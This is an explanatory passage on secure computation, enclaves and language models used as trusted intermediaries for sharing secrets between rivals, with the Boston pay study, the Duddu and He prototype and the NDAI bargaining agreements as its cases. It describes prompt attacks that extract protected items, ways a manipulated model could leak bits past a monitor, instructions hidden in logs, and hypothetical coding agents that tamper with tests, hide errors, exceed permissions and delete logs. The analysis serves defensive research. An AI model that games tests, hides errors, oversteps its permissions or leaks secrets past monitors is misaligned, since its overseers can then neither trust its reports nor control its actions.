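In a survey after the bidding, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential, and only 3% disagreed. Bogetoft and colleagues think this reflects the money at stake and the clear conflict between Danisco's interests and the farmers', rather than support for their technology, which most farmers would never have heard of. Danisco and DKS were satisfied and repeated the auction in later years. But the researchers had worked for free, so the first auction did not show that the method could compete commercially with a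 consultancy.

The Danish auction's designers also considered sending all the bids to a single secure hardware device. They objected that the device would hold every bid in readable form and that somebody would have to install it, update it and back it up, so the two sides would still have to agree on whom to trust. Attestation answers part of this objection, but the device would still be a single point of attack.

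### The Boston pay study

In Boston the obstacle was legal. Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* recounts that more than 50 of the city's largest employers had pledged to contribute data to a study of the gender pay gap. Their lawyers and human resources staff then refused to let the data leave the companies' servers. No institution wanted to host the data either, since a leak could expose both the employers and the host to lawsuits.

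Computer scientists at Boston University proposed a simpler form of secret sharing, with two parties instead of three servers. Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, give the details. The university runs a server, and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which organizes the study, receives the result. An employer whose figure is 12 would contribute it like this:

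1. The employer's web browser picks a random number, say 45, and adds it to the figure. It sends the sum, 57, to the university.
2. It encrypts the 45 so that only the Council can read it, and leaves that with the university as well.
3. The university adds up the disguised figures from all the employers.
4. The Council collects this sum and the encrypted random numbers. It decrypts the random numbers, adds them up and subtracts them from the sum.

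If d_i is an employer's figure and m_i its random number, the Council computes

Σ(d_i + m_i) − Σm_i = Σd_i

which is the total for all the employers. The university cannot read the random numbers, and the Council does not see the individual disguised figures. If the two colluded, they could recover everything, since 57 − 45 = 12. The researchers relied on the fact that both had reputations to protect and would be legally liable.

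The lawyers accepted this because no single outsider would ever hold readable payroll data. The method was also simple enough to explain to people with no background in cryptography, the code was open to inspection, and employers needed only a browser and a spreadsheet. Even so, Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024) found in *PETs in Practice* that the project took two years from first idea to deployment, partly because the university had to explain it to so many people. Some companies still demanded a non-disclosure agreement, although the numbers they sent meant nothing on their own. Lapets and colleagues suggest that an enforceable promise not to collude would have protected these companies better, which seems right because collusion was the main remaining way for their data to leak.

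About 40 employers took part in 2015 and 114 in 2017. The 2017 data covered 166,705 employees, roughly 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. The Council learned only the totals for all companies, broken down by gender, ethnicity and type of job, and the server computed them only after at least five employers had contributed. From the 2017 totals, the Council calculated that white women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned, and Black women earned 52 cents.

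The latest round, in 2025, covered 125,000 employees at 101 organizations. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gender gap fell from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12, while the racial gap grew from 27 cents to 31. Employers volunteer for the study, so some of the change may come from differences in which employers took part.

### Wider use

An association of Estonian technology companies used multi-party computation twice in 2011 to compare its members' profits, labor costs and exports. Three member companies hosted the servers, but Talviste reports that one person administered all three because resources were short. That person could have reconstructed every figure. The association's board later concluded that it did not need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method.

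Companies have also pooled figures on cyberattacks, which are closer to what AI companies might share. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* describes SCRAM, a platform built at MIT. Seven large companies entered encrypted information about their defenses and their financial losses from attacks over two years. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments*, each company then used its own secret key to help unlock only the combined result. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre has a system, SecureNed, for sharing information on threats and incidents. Its supplier, Roseman Labs, says in *Make National Security threats visible, with data you can't see* that more than 100 organizations use it.

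The largest recent example grew out of the Boston study. A 2024 Massachusetts law requires employers with more than 100 employees to submit data on the makeup of their workforce. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) draws on 1,526 forms from private and nonprofit employers, covering about 760,000 people. Researchers analyzed the data with multi-party computation, then applied differential privacy, which adds small random errors to the published results so that readers can learn little about any one person or organization. Each published count for these employers has a 95% chance of being within 45 people of the true count.

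Random errors would help the three AI companies less. To hide whether Company C had 20 incidents or none, the errors would have to be around 20, or half the total.

The state study also protected its inputs less well than the Boston one. Employers submitted their forms as PDF files, some handwritten, so the researchers had to extract the numbers with text-recognition software before the encrypted analysis. They received 2,294 submissions and could extract data from 1,962. They kept the files on computers that were never connected to the internet and corrected large errors by hand. Until the encrypted analysis began, employers had to trust the researchers as they would any other intermediary.

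### Fixed questions and unchecked answers

The parties have to turn their question into arithmetic before anyone enters data. In Boston, a session lasts about two weeks, and the Council cannot change its questions once it has begun. The university has to write new code before the Council can add an indicator. The 2025 data showed that men's average pay had fallen, but not why. An auditor with access to the payrolls could have looked into it immediately.

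Participants can also enter false inputs, as in Yao's protocol. If Company C enters 2 incidents instead of 20, the servers publish a total of 21 and nothing looks wrong. A program can reject some impossible entries, but a plausible false one would pass. The Danish researchers worked out how their servers could check that a farmer's bids rose or fell with the price as they should, although they judged the risk too small to justify the check in the actual auction.

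Honest mistakes are a problem too, because nobody can look through the entries for one with an extra zero. The Boston web form warns employers about suspicious figures and lets them resubmit during the session, but an employer who overlooks the warning can make the total wrong for everyone.

### Why a question about causes does not fit

Cryptographers describe a computation as a circuit, a fixed plan of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and comparisons. The servers have to follow the same plan whatever the secrets are, because a step taken only for certain secrets would reveal something about them. Adding up three incident counts takes a handful of operations. Much larger tasks are possible if the people planning the computation know in advance what each field of the data contains. Estonian researchers knew this in 2015, so they could import about 16 million tax records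 and 200,000 education records to study whether students with jobs graduate late.

Now suppose the three AI companies want to know whether their agents failed for the same reason. Their logs have no field for the reason. One log might show that an agent edited a test after three failed runs, another that the agent replaced the expected result with whatever the program produced, and the third might contain only a list of commands. An engineer might recognize the same fault in all three. A circuit that compared the words in the logs would probably miss it, and would also match logs that use the same words about different faults. To do better, its designers would have to anticipate the many ways each possible cause can appear in a log.

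The companies could simplify the question by classifying their incidents first. They might agree on a list of 50 causes, and each would enter 1 for every cause it had seen and 0 for the rest. The servers would add the three entries for each cause and report those with a sum of at least 2. This requires only a small circuit, and the result could be useful. But each company's engineers would have to make the difficult judgments on their own before the computation began, perhaps by different standards. A cause missing from the list could not appear in the result.

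A language model can read the logs themselves. It consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so in principle it is a circuit too. But it performs billions of operations for every word, which makes it very slow to run under cryptography.

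## A language model as the trusted third party

Researchers have nevertheless run language models under cryptography. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) compares 62 systems that do this. For models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the published times range from 23 seconds to almost 14 minutes per token. The fastest of these systems needs at least 255 gigabytes of key material for each query, and its time doesn't include preparing the keys. A newer system, *Cachemir* (2026), takes a little under 100 seconds per token with a model of 8 billion parameters, or almost three hours for a paragraph of 100 tokens.

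A model with 70 billion parameters produces a token in tens of milliseconds without cryptography, but Das and colleagues estimate that it would need between two minutes and several hours per token with it.

Steps such as softmax are a bigger problem for a language model than the multiplications. Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions, using exponentials and a division. Servers that hold only shares of the numbers need many rounds of messages for such a step, as they do for a comparison. Most of the 62 systems approximate these steps or change the model in other ways, and only seven run it unchanged. The largest ordinary model that any of them fully protects has 13 billion parameters, a maximum that has not changed since 2024.

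### Matching by meaning

A cheaper option is to do the reading before the cryptography begins. Software can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues (2025), in *Synopsis*, used this to let journalists study WhatsApp messages without reading them. They turned 34,024 messages in Hindi into lists of 500 numbers each. A journalist types a query, and servers using multi-party computation count the messages whose meaning is close to it and add a small random error. This takes about 30 seconds. The embeddings have to stay encrypted, because it is often possible to reconstruct the original text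 from them.

The three AI companies could compare descriptions of their incidents in the same way, and would find matches that comparing words would miss. But an embedding captures what a text is about, which isn't necessarily what caused the incident. Incidents in which two agents edited tests for unrelated reasons would look alike, while a list of commands and an engineer's summary of the same fault might not. This method could pick out incidents that deserve closer examination, but someone or something would still have to examine them.

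### Trusted Capable Model Environments

In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed letting a model read the secrets as plain text in an environment the parties can trust. They call this a Trusted Capable Model Environment. As in their version of the millionaires' problem, the parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the inputs and output.

In one example, rival research groups want to avoid working on the same question. Each group submits a list of its projects, and the only possible output is yes or no. No formula could determine whether two project descriptions amount to the same research, but a model might.

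The environment needs three properties:

- It retains no state. The model keeps nothing from one use to the next, so private data cannot turn up in a later answer.
- The flow of information is fixed. The parties decide beforehand what may go in and come out, and they can verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force.
- The model is trustworthy and capable. It can do the task to a standard that the parties accept, and its behavior matches what they expect of it.

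As an extreme example, the researchers imagine a chip with an open model built into it. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints. They put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals and switch it off after each use to clear its memory. The chip can output only a number from 1 to 10. In practice, the researchers expected people to start with enclaves, which at the time could provide each property only in part.

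They compare the idea with multi-party computation, which relies on mathematical assumptions or on servers that don't collude. With a language model, the parties rely on the model and the environment it runs in. The two approaches also scale differently. Suppose two companies want to know how many customer age groups they both target. A small circuit can count them, and cryptography probably needs less computation for this than a language model would. But the circuit grows with every category and attribute the companies add, while the computation a model needs stays roughly constant.

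Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether a model could check an exact rule. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model of the time, a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points, each with a coloring in three colors. The task was to determine whether any two connected points had the same color. The model was right only 35% of the time. Of the colorings it approved, 83% were valid, but it approved only 14% of all the valid ones. It did better at writing a program to do the check.

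That model is long out of date, so the score is weak evidence of what current models can do. But the researchers' suggestion to combine models with ordinary code, which can do such exact checks, still seems right.

Schneier called the proposal "still mostly science fiction today" in March 2025. By October, Google was using some of the same ideas. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the company studies what people record with its Recorder app. If a phone's owner has agreed, the phone encrypts transcripts and uploads them. An enclave holds the keys and releases them only to programs that the phone has approved. A small open model in another enclave sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google receives only the totals, with random errors added. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025)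 adds that the software resets the model after every transcript so that nothing carries over to the next.

The random errors protect users whatever the prompt is. Even if an engineer wrote a prompt to single out one person, the totals would not reveal that person's answer. But this protection only works with many users. With only three companies, either the model has to keep secrets out of its answers, or the parties have to restrict the answers so tightly that they could contain hardly any secret information.

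### The prototype and its three tasks

Duddu and He built a prototype that relies mainly on the model to keep secrets out, and published it in September 2026. They describe it as the first implementation of the idea. It runs on an Intel processor with the company's TDX enclave technology and an Nvidia H100 chip in its confidential mode. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B, on three tasks:

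- Questions about a private document. One party supplies a text and the others ask about it. In the researchers' example, a passage on Old English contains three protected names: Tyne, Mercia and Early West Saxon. If someone asks from which language people translated literature into West Saxon, the answer should be "Latin" and nothing more. The test used 250 passages and 1,250 questions.
- Common categories across private sets. Each party supplies a set of texts and learns only which categories appear in every set. The test used 250 short Wikipedia texts in 14 categories.
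- Search in a private database. The parties ask questions that the model must answer from a collection of records, without anyone learning which records it used. The test used 1,000 passages and 250 questions.

The researchers' example of finding common categories also shows that such answers can be disputed. Alice's set contains warfarin and aspirin, Bob's clopidogrel and naproxen, and Charlie's heparin and diclofenac. The question is which classes of drugs with a bleeding risk all three prescribe, and the expected answer is "Anticoagulants and NSAIDs". But clopidogrel is an antiplatelet drug, which prevents clots in a different way from anticoagulants, so a pharmacologist could object that Bob prescribes no anticoagulants. Shumailov and colleagues had this kind of imprecision in mind when they called their guarantees heuristic.

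### How the prototype keeps secrets out of answers

An enclave prevents the operator from reading the inputs, but the model inside can still repeat them in its answer. Duddu and He attacked the unprotected models with prompts designed to extract the protected items. In some prompts, they posed as a developer debugging the system or asked for the text in an encoded form. They began others with at least 24 made-up examples of a model disclosing such items. Ministral and gemma disclosed protected items in 99% to 100% of their answers.

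The first defense is latent adversarial training, which prepares a model for an attacker who can tamper with its internal calculations. Slightly simplified, the training minimizes

max over δ of [−log(1 − P)] + β × D

Here δ is a small change to the numbers inside the model, and P is the probability that the model then discloses a protected item. The penalty −log(1 − P) rises from about 0.01 when P is 1% to about 4.6 when P is 99%. D measures how far the model's behavior has drifted from the original's, and β sets the weight given to that drift. Each round of training searches for the change δ that causes the most disclosure, then adjusts the model to resist it. A model that resists such direct tampering should also resist clever prompts.

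The second defense is a separate monitor model, Qwen3-8B, which checks every answer for protected items, including hints and paraphrases. If it finds any, it rewrites the answer without them. Otherwise, the system releases the answer unchanged. The system treats an unreadable verdict from the monitor as a leak.

The length of an answer might also reveal how many categories the parties share, and an outsider can estimate it by timing the model, which writes token by token. The prototype therefore generates a fixed number of tokens, 48 for a single question, and strips out the padding afterwards. But timing still seems to reveal whether the monitor objected, because an answer that passes takes 10.5 to 11.8 seconds and one that needs rewriting takes about 40. The system could prevent this by always taking 40 seconds.

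Database search needs one more precaution, because the operator may see which records a search opens. Opening only the records most similar to the question is faster, but in the test, an observer who guessed among the opened records would have picked a relevant one 63% of the time. The prototype instead reads every record in the same order for every question and takes notes as it goes, which reduced the figure to 5%. At about two to three seconds per record, reading 1,000 records one by one takes between half an hour and an hour, and Duddu and He consider the method impractical for more than 100,000.

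### A chain of attestations

The attestation described earlier identifies the program in an enclave. The prototype extends this to each step, so that a party can check how the system produced the answer it received:

1. The enclave hashes the model's weights and signs the result, which shows which model ran.
2. It hashes and signs each party's input. This fixes the input without revealing it.
3. It signs a hash that covers the prompt, the two earlier attestations and the model's answer.
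4. It signs the monitor's verdict together with the attestation of the answer.
5. If the monitor raised an alarm, the enclave also signs the rewritten answer.

The third step is

σ_answer = Sign(Hash(prompt, σ_inputs, σ_model, answer), nonce)

Each signature covers the earlier ones, so nobody can swap the model or an input afterwards without breaking the chain of signatures. For database search, another attestation certifies that the model went through every record.

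Signing everything separately for every party would be slow, so the enclave combines the records of a batch. With four parties, it hashes each party's question and answer into a value L and signs only

root = Hash(Hash(L_A, L_B), Hash(L_C, L_D))

Party C gets its own L_C, plus L_D and the combined hash of A and B. It can use these to recompute the root and check the signature without learning what the other parties asked or received.

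The chain proves that a particular model gave a particular answer to particular inputs. It does not prove that the answer is right.

### Results

Duddu and He score accuracy with F1, which combines the share of reported items that are correct (precision) with the share of correct items that the model reported (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the sets have three categories in common and the model reports two of them plus a wrong one, precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. Leakage is the share of answers under attack that disclosed a protected item, literally or indirectly.

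| Task | Model | F1, unprotected | F1, protected | Leakage, unprotected | Leakage, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Ministral-8B | 0.637 | 0.624 | 100% | 3% |
| Document | gemma-2-9b | 0.813 | 0.804 | 100% | 1% |
| Document | OLMo-2-7B | 0.731 | 0.714 | 59% | 2% |
| Categories | Ministral-8B | 0.684 | 0.671 | 100% | 2% |
| Categories | gemma-2-9b | 0.778 | 0.638 | 99% | 4% |
| Categories | OLMo-2-7B | 0.684 | 0.689 | 49% | 3% |
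| Database | Ministral-8B | 0.639 | 0.623 | 100% | 3% |
| Database | gemma-2-9b | 0.660 | 0.627 | 99% | 3% |
| Database | OLMo-2-7B | 0.687 | 0.671 | 80% | 0% |

The protection reduced leakage to 4% or less in every case, usually with little loss of accuracy. The exception was gemma on the category task, where F1 fell from 0.778 to 0.638. This task is the closest to what the three companies want, and no protected model scored above 0.69 on it. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and common sense also fell, by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

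Training alone brought leakage under attack down to between 4% and 23%, and the monitor reduced it further. But when Duddu and He asked gemma to describe or spell out protected items from the database instead of naming them, training raised leakage from 67% to 89%. The monitor then cut it to 5%.

The models took about two to three seconds to answer a question about a document. The monitor's check added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4 seconds. Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time, apart from about a minute at startup to hash the weights. Even with a rewrite, the prototype delivers a complete checked answer in less time than most of the cryptographic systems take to produce one token.

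### What the tests could have missed

The leakage figures count only items marked in advance for protection. Duddu and He used Presidio, a Microsoft program, to mark names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. The training and the monitor also covered only these items. The researchers acknowledge that true leakage may be higher. For AI companies it could be much higher, because their most valuable secrets are rarely names or dates. One sentence about how a company rewards its agents during training could help a rival more than every email address in the logs. Xiao and colleagues make a similar objection to software that removes sensitive details by looking for patterns.

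Duddu and He also left the hardest situation out of their tests. They dropped every question whose correct answer overlapped with a protected item, so answering properly never required revealing a secret. Rivals will often ask about what the others want to protect.

Another weakness is that Qwen3-8B served as the monitor, and a separate copy of it judged whether the released answers contained indirect leaks. The researchers chose this model because it comes from a different company than the three models under test, which should keep it from favoring them. But the judge will probably overlook the same hints as the monitor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that even different models often make the same mistakes. In one of its datasets, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time,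 against 33% by chance.

The counts of literal leaks don't have this problem, since they came from simple text matching, and they were also 4% or less under attack. But on the category task, the judge's figures matched the literal counts exactly for every model, with and without protection, so the judge found no answers that leaked only indirectly, even with prompts designed to elicit hints. Either there were no such leaks or the judge missed them. The monitor was also weakest on this task, catching between 75% and 95% of leaks, depending on the model.

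A judge from another family of models would help, but perhaps not enough. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one comparison, but did not remove their shared blind spot. Having people who knew the secrets read a sample of the answers would be more convincing.

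Duddu and He did not study side channels other than the length of answers and the choice of records. Cheu and colleagues make the same reservation about Google's system. A later section returns to such attacks and to the risks of using a model whose weights anyone can study.

The models were small, and larger ones would probably find common categories more accurately, so the F1 scores likely understate what the approach can achieve. The leakage figures may not carry over to larger models, though, because a more capable model can hint at a secret more subtly. The texts were also short, whereas a month of an AI company's logs could run to millions of tokens.

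### Three companies compare their failures

The prototype looked for categories that appear in every party's set. The three AI companies would rather know which types of failure at least two of them share, since a fault doesn't have to affect everyone to be worth a joint investigation. Nobody has tested this version, but the companies could set it up as follows:

1. They agree on an open model, a prompt and a list of 50 failure types with definitions. The only permitted output is a selection from the list.
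2. Each company publishes a commitment to its logs, checks the enclave's attestation and sends the logs in encrypted form.
3. The model reads one company's logs and notes which types it finds. The software then resets it before the next company's turn.
4. A few lines of ordinary code count the companies for each type and release the types with a count of at least two.
5. The enclave signs the result and erases everything else.

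In the cryptographic version in the previous section, each company's engineers had to classify their own incidents. Here, the same model applies the same definitions to all the logs. It also reads each company's logs separately, which limits sabotage. A company that hides instructions to the model in its logs can distort its own entry, but the model has no access to the other companies' logs while it reads them.

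The fixed list provides much of the protection that training and monitoring provide in the prototype, because the output has no place for a customer's name or a piece of code. A manipulated model could still leak about six characters through its choices, because a selection from 50 types can carry 50 bits. The list also leaves out any failure that nobody anticipated. With an entry for "other", the companies could learn that something is missing, but not whether they share it.

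Suppose Company A's agents tamper with tests and hide errors, B's tamper with tests and exceed their permissions, and C's hide errors and delete logs. The correct output is "tampering with tests, hiding errors". What a company learns about a type of failure depends on whether its own agents have it:

| The company's own agents | The type is in the output | What the company learns about its rivals |
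|---|---|---|
| have the failure | yes | at least one of them has it |
| have the failure | no | neither has it |
| don't have the failure | yes | both have it |
| don't have the failure | no | at most one has it |

Company A learns that the agents of at least one rival tamper with tests and those of at least one hide errors, but not which rivals. B learns more because its own agents don't hide errors, so it knows that A's and C's do. It also knows that neither rival has its problem with permissions. C can likewise conclude that A's and B's agents tamper with tests and that neither rival's agents delete logs.

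This information leaks through the output itself, so any protected version must reveal as much. The model's mistakes would make conclusions drawn from the output less certain, but also make the output less useful. If the model recognizes a failure in a company's logs 90% of the time, it will find a failure that exactly two companies share only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

The companies could reveal less by changing the question. For instance, the enclave could tell each company only about failures the model found in that company's logs. B would then learn nothing about hidden errors, and a company would have to submit its own failures to find out who shares them. That would reduce the temptation to free ride, though a company could get around the rule by planting fake incidents in its logs.

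Even from a correct output, A learns only that another company's agents tamper with tests, not what causes them to do it. To fix the problem, engineers would want to know which tasks trigger it and how the other company trained its agents. Sharing each of these details would give away more information, so the companies would have to negotiate over who reveals what.

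## AI agents bargaining over secrets inside an enclave

Companies could hold that kind of negotiation inside an enclave too. Suppose a small company has worked out how to train coding agents that don't tamper with tests. It could earn $40 million from the method on its own, while a large AI company could earn $100 million from it. Arrow's disclosure paradox stands in the way of a sale, because the large company doesn't want to pay before seeing the method and the small company doesn't want to reveal it before being paid.

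*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent into an enclave, where the two agents settle the deal. The paper calls this an NDAI agreement, after the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) it could replace. As a cautionary tale, it cites the English clockmaker John Harrison, who built a clock accurate enough to find a ship's longitude at sea. He showed it to the officials in charge of the reward, who kept changing the conditions, and he waited forty years for his money.

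### How the deal works

1. Each company sends its agent into the enclave. The seller's agent carries the secret, and the buyer's agent carries a budget.
2. The seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, which examines it and estimates its value.
3. The agents bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller in a single step.
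5. If either agent walks away, or time runs out, the enclave deletes the secret and the whole conversation.

Without the enclave, the seller discloses nothing and earns $40 million alone, while the buyer gets nothing. A deal inside the enclave raises the total to $100 million, so there is an extra $60 million to divide. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents use a standard rule called Nash bargaining, which picks the split that maximizes

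(seller's payoff − 40) × (buyer's payoff − 0)

where the payoffs add up to 100. The product is largest when each side gets half of the extra 60. The seller ends up with 40 + 30 = $70 million and the buyer with $30 million. In general, the seller's share of the secret's value is

θ = (1 + α) / 2

where α is the fraction of the value that the seller could earn alone, here 0.4.

The buyer might try to do better by giving its agent only $45 million. The seller's agent would then choose between $45 million and no deal, which is worth $40 million. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the seller's agent could release only part of the secret for that price, or that the seller could insist on checking the budget first.

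They also considered having the seller prove individual claims about the secret with zero-knowledge proofs, and found two problems. First, the buyer has to know what to ask. In their example, someone who wants a forklift gets proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little gasoline, pays, and receives an elephant. Second, a proven claim can itself be valuable. During the Second World War, learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have saved rival programs from trying many approaches that didn't work. An agent that sees the whole secret can notice that the product isn't what the buyer wants, and its owner learns nothing until there is a deal.

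Even a failed negotiation can reveal something about the seller's method, because the buyer always learns whether there was a deal. The buyer could tell its agent to walk away only if the method relies on a certain kind of training data. If the agent returned without a deal, the buyer would have learned about that data for free. To prevent this, the companies would have to inspect the instructions each gives its agent, or the seller could charge a fee for every attempt.

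### Agents that forget

Researchers had already tested the idea of an agent that either buys information or forgets it. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market that sold passages from 725 research papers. They gave buyers' agents a budget and questions from a set of 110. When a buyer's agent posted a question, sellers' agents replied with complete passages and their prices. The buyer's agent read the most promising passages and decided which to pay for, and the software erased the others from the agent's memory.

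Agents that read passages before buying chose better than agents that saw only the titles of papers and sections. GPT-4 bought the best passage and nothing else 17 percentage points more often, and Llama 2 did so 18 points more often, but GPT-3.5 improved by only 5 points. The order of the passages affected these old models' choices, and GPT-3.5 often bought two rewordings of the same passage unless Rahaman and colleagues had it act out a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who watched the budget. The prices were fixed, so the agents never had to bargain. The agents forgot because the simulation's rules made them, and no one tried to break those rules.

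Schlegel and Sun study what else a credible promise to forget could achieve. Players in their model can take an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories, and the other players see them take it. Sometimes the player who forgets benefits. Suppose a shopkeeper sells an item to the same customer two days in a row. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days, and the shopkeeper knows only that it is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1.

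If the shop remembers the first day, it charges $0.30 and doubles the price on the second day for a customer who bought. Customers anticipate this, so only those who would pay at least $0.60 buy on the first day. They make up 40% of customers and pay $0.90 in total. Another 30% wait and pay $0.30 on the second day. The shop's average revenue is

0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = $0.45

If the shop forgets its customers overnight, it charges $0.50 each day. Half of the customers buy on both days, so the shop earns an average of $0.50 per customer. The customers no longer have a reason to hide how much they would pay.

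Schlegel and Sun also imagine two hostile countries whose generals inspect each other's secret weapons, agree on who would win a war, negotiate a settlement on that basis, and then forget what they saw. The settlement would still reveal a good deal about each side's strength, which is output leakage again. The 2026 paper *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives a more everyday example of a medical AI system that looks for suitable blood donors, who would be reluctant to share details such as their HIV status. In all these cases, forgetting works only if nobody has kept a copy elsewhere, because an enclave can erase an agent's memory but not outside records such as the shop's own sales records.

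### How valuable a secret can an enclave protect?

Stephenson and colleagues would split the secret into shares, as in the Danish beet auction, and spread these over enclaves run by different providers. Any k providers could reconstruct the secret together, but fewer could not. The danger is that k of them collude to steal the secret, worth ω, and divide the proceeds.

Let D be the probability that someone detects the theft, and C the penalty that each provider then pays. Stealing is not worthwhile if

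(1 − D) × ω/k ≤ D × C

Suppose each provider's breach has an independent probability p of detection. The theft goes unnoticed only if all k breaches do, so 1 − D = (1 − p)^k. Putting this into the inequality and solving for ω gives the security limit:

ω ≤ k × (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C / (1 − p)^k

The paper's intermediate step doesn't match this formula. It uses p^k as the probability of detection, but p^k is the probability of detecting every breach. The last column of the table shows the limit that using p^k would imply. The penalty is $10 million throughout.

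| Providers who must collude (k) | Limit at p = 0.5 | Limit at p = 0.1 | Limit at p = 0.5, using p^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $1.1 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $60 million | $4.7 million | $6.7 million |
| 3 | $210 million | $11 million | $4.3 million |

With p^k, adding providers would make a secret less safe, which defeats the purpose of having several. The final formula is almost certainly the intended one, because the paper's appendix builds on the same detection term.

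The $100 million training method would be safe with three providers if each breach had a 50% chance of detection. If that chance were 10%, the seller should disclose only about $11 million worth of the method. If the method can be disclosed in part, the seller's payoff rises from $40 million to about $43 million and the buyer gets about $3 million, so most of the gain from the deal is lost.

Secrets worth billions are harder to protect. Stephenson and colleagues estimate that a scheme in which any three of five cloud providers can reconstruct a secret can protect secrets worth up to roughly $1 billion. They assume that each breach has a 0.5% chance of detection and that conspiracies are easier to spot than separate breaches, which raises the overall chance of detecting a conspiracy to 4.4%. They also assume that a provider caught stealing would lose its entire confidential computing business,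 worth about $7.5 billion. They call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result is sensitive to them. If conspiracies are no easier to spot than separate breaches, the limit falls to about $340 million. Protecting a $10 billion secret would require a detection chance of nearly 12% per breach.

Even the $1 billion figure seems optimistic. A thief can copy a secret and leave the original in place, so its owner may never notice. The limit also applies to the total value of everything a single theft would expose, so ten secrets worth $200 million each in the same enclaves would exceed it. If all the providers use the same chip, one flaw could open every enclave. The calculation also assumes that thieves fear losing business, but a government that orders its cloud companies to hand over a rival country's secrets would not be deterred by their lost revenue. To protect their most valuable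 training methods, the leading AI companies would need other safeguards as well, or would have to trade only less valuable pieces.

### Agents that make mistakes

So far, both agents have known exactly what to pay. Suppose instead that the buyer's agent aims to offer $70 million but misses by up to $20 million in either direction, with every error equally likely. The seller's agent rejects any offer below $70 million, so half of the deals fail. In the other half, the buyer pays $80 million on average. Its expected gain falls from $30 million to $10 million, and the seller's expected payoff falls from $70 million to $60 million.

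Both companies are still better off than without the enclave. Stephenson and colleagues prove that this holds for moderate errors in general, because the seller's agent turns down low offers and the budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay. In their model, though, an offer that is even slightly too low ends the negotiation, so half of the deals fail however small the errors are. Their claim that these safeguards preserve most of the gains is therefore too generous. An agent that could make a second offer would save many of the failed deals.

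A company may also find it hard to tell whether its agent bargained well. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that negotiate for users under privacy limits, found that reaching an agreement does not show that an agent represented its user faithfully. The company could review an ordinary negotiator's work by reading the transcript, but an enclave that deletes the conversation prevents this, at least when the talks fail.

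### Do agents trust an enclave?

An NDAI agreement also requires the seller's agent to disclose the secret, but the agent may be too cautious to do so. A language model runs the same way on an ordinary server as in an enclave, so only the text it receives can indicate where it is running. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models respond to such text.

Each model played the agent of an inventor. Its instructions explained NDAI agreements and told it to balance progress toward a deal against the risk of leaks. A buyer's agent then asked for the full technical details of the invention. There were four conditions:

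- The instructions said that the agent was not in an enclave and that its messages might leak.
- The instructions said that it was in an enclave.
- They said the same, and the agent also had to run an attestation check, which passed.
- They said the same, but the check failed.

With ten inventions and five repetitions, this came to 2,000 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

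| Condition | All ten models | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in an enclave | 0.303 | 0.587 | 0.629 | 0.184 |
| Enclave claimed | 0.445 | 0.894 | 0.750 | 0.237 |
| Attestation passed | 0.468 | 0.926 | 0.219 | 0.640 |
| Attestation failed | 0.091 | 0.437 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

The claim of an enclave was enough to make the agents disclose much more on average, and a passing attestation check added almost nothing. But the check's effect varied widely by model. Seven of the ten models disclosed more after it passed than after the claim alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed almost three times as much. The other three disclosed less, and GPT-4o's score fell by 71%. All ten disclosed less after a failed check than after the claim alone, though GPT-5.2 still disclosed over 40% of the invention.

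Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can recognize danger but can't reliably recognize safety. That may be too pessimistic about NDAI agreements. The inventor can check the attestation with ordinary software before sending the secret, then instruct the agent to disclose everything, whereas the agents in the experiment had to weigh the risk themselves. They also wrote only one reply, and a sensible negotiator might hold back some details at first. The results are more worrying for an agent that carries secrets and has to decide where it is safe to reveal them, since an attacker could falsely tell it that it is in an enclave.

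The researchers simulated the enclave and wrote the text of the attestation results themselves. They argue that this makes little difference, because a model receives only text either way, and that a real enclave would have hidden the replies they wanted to score.

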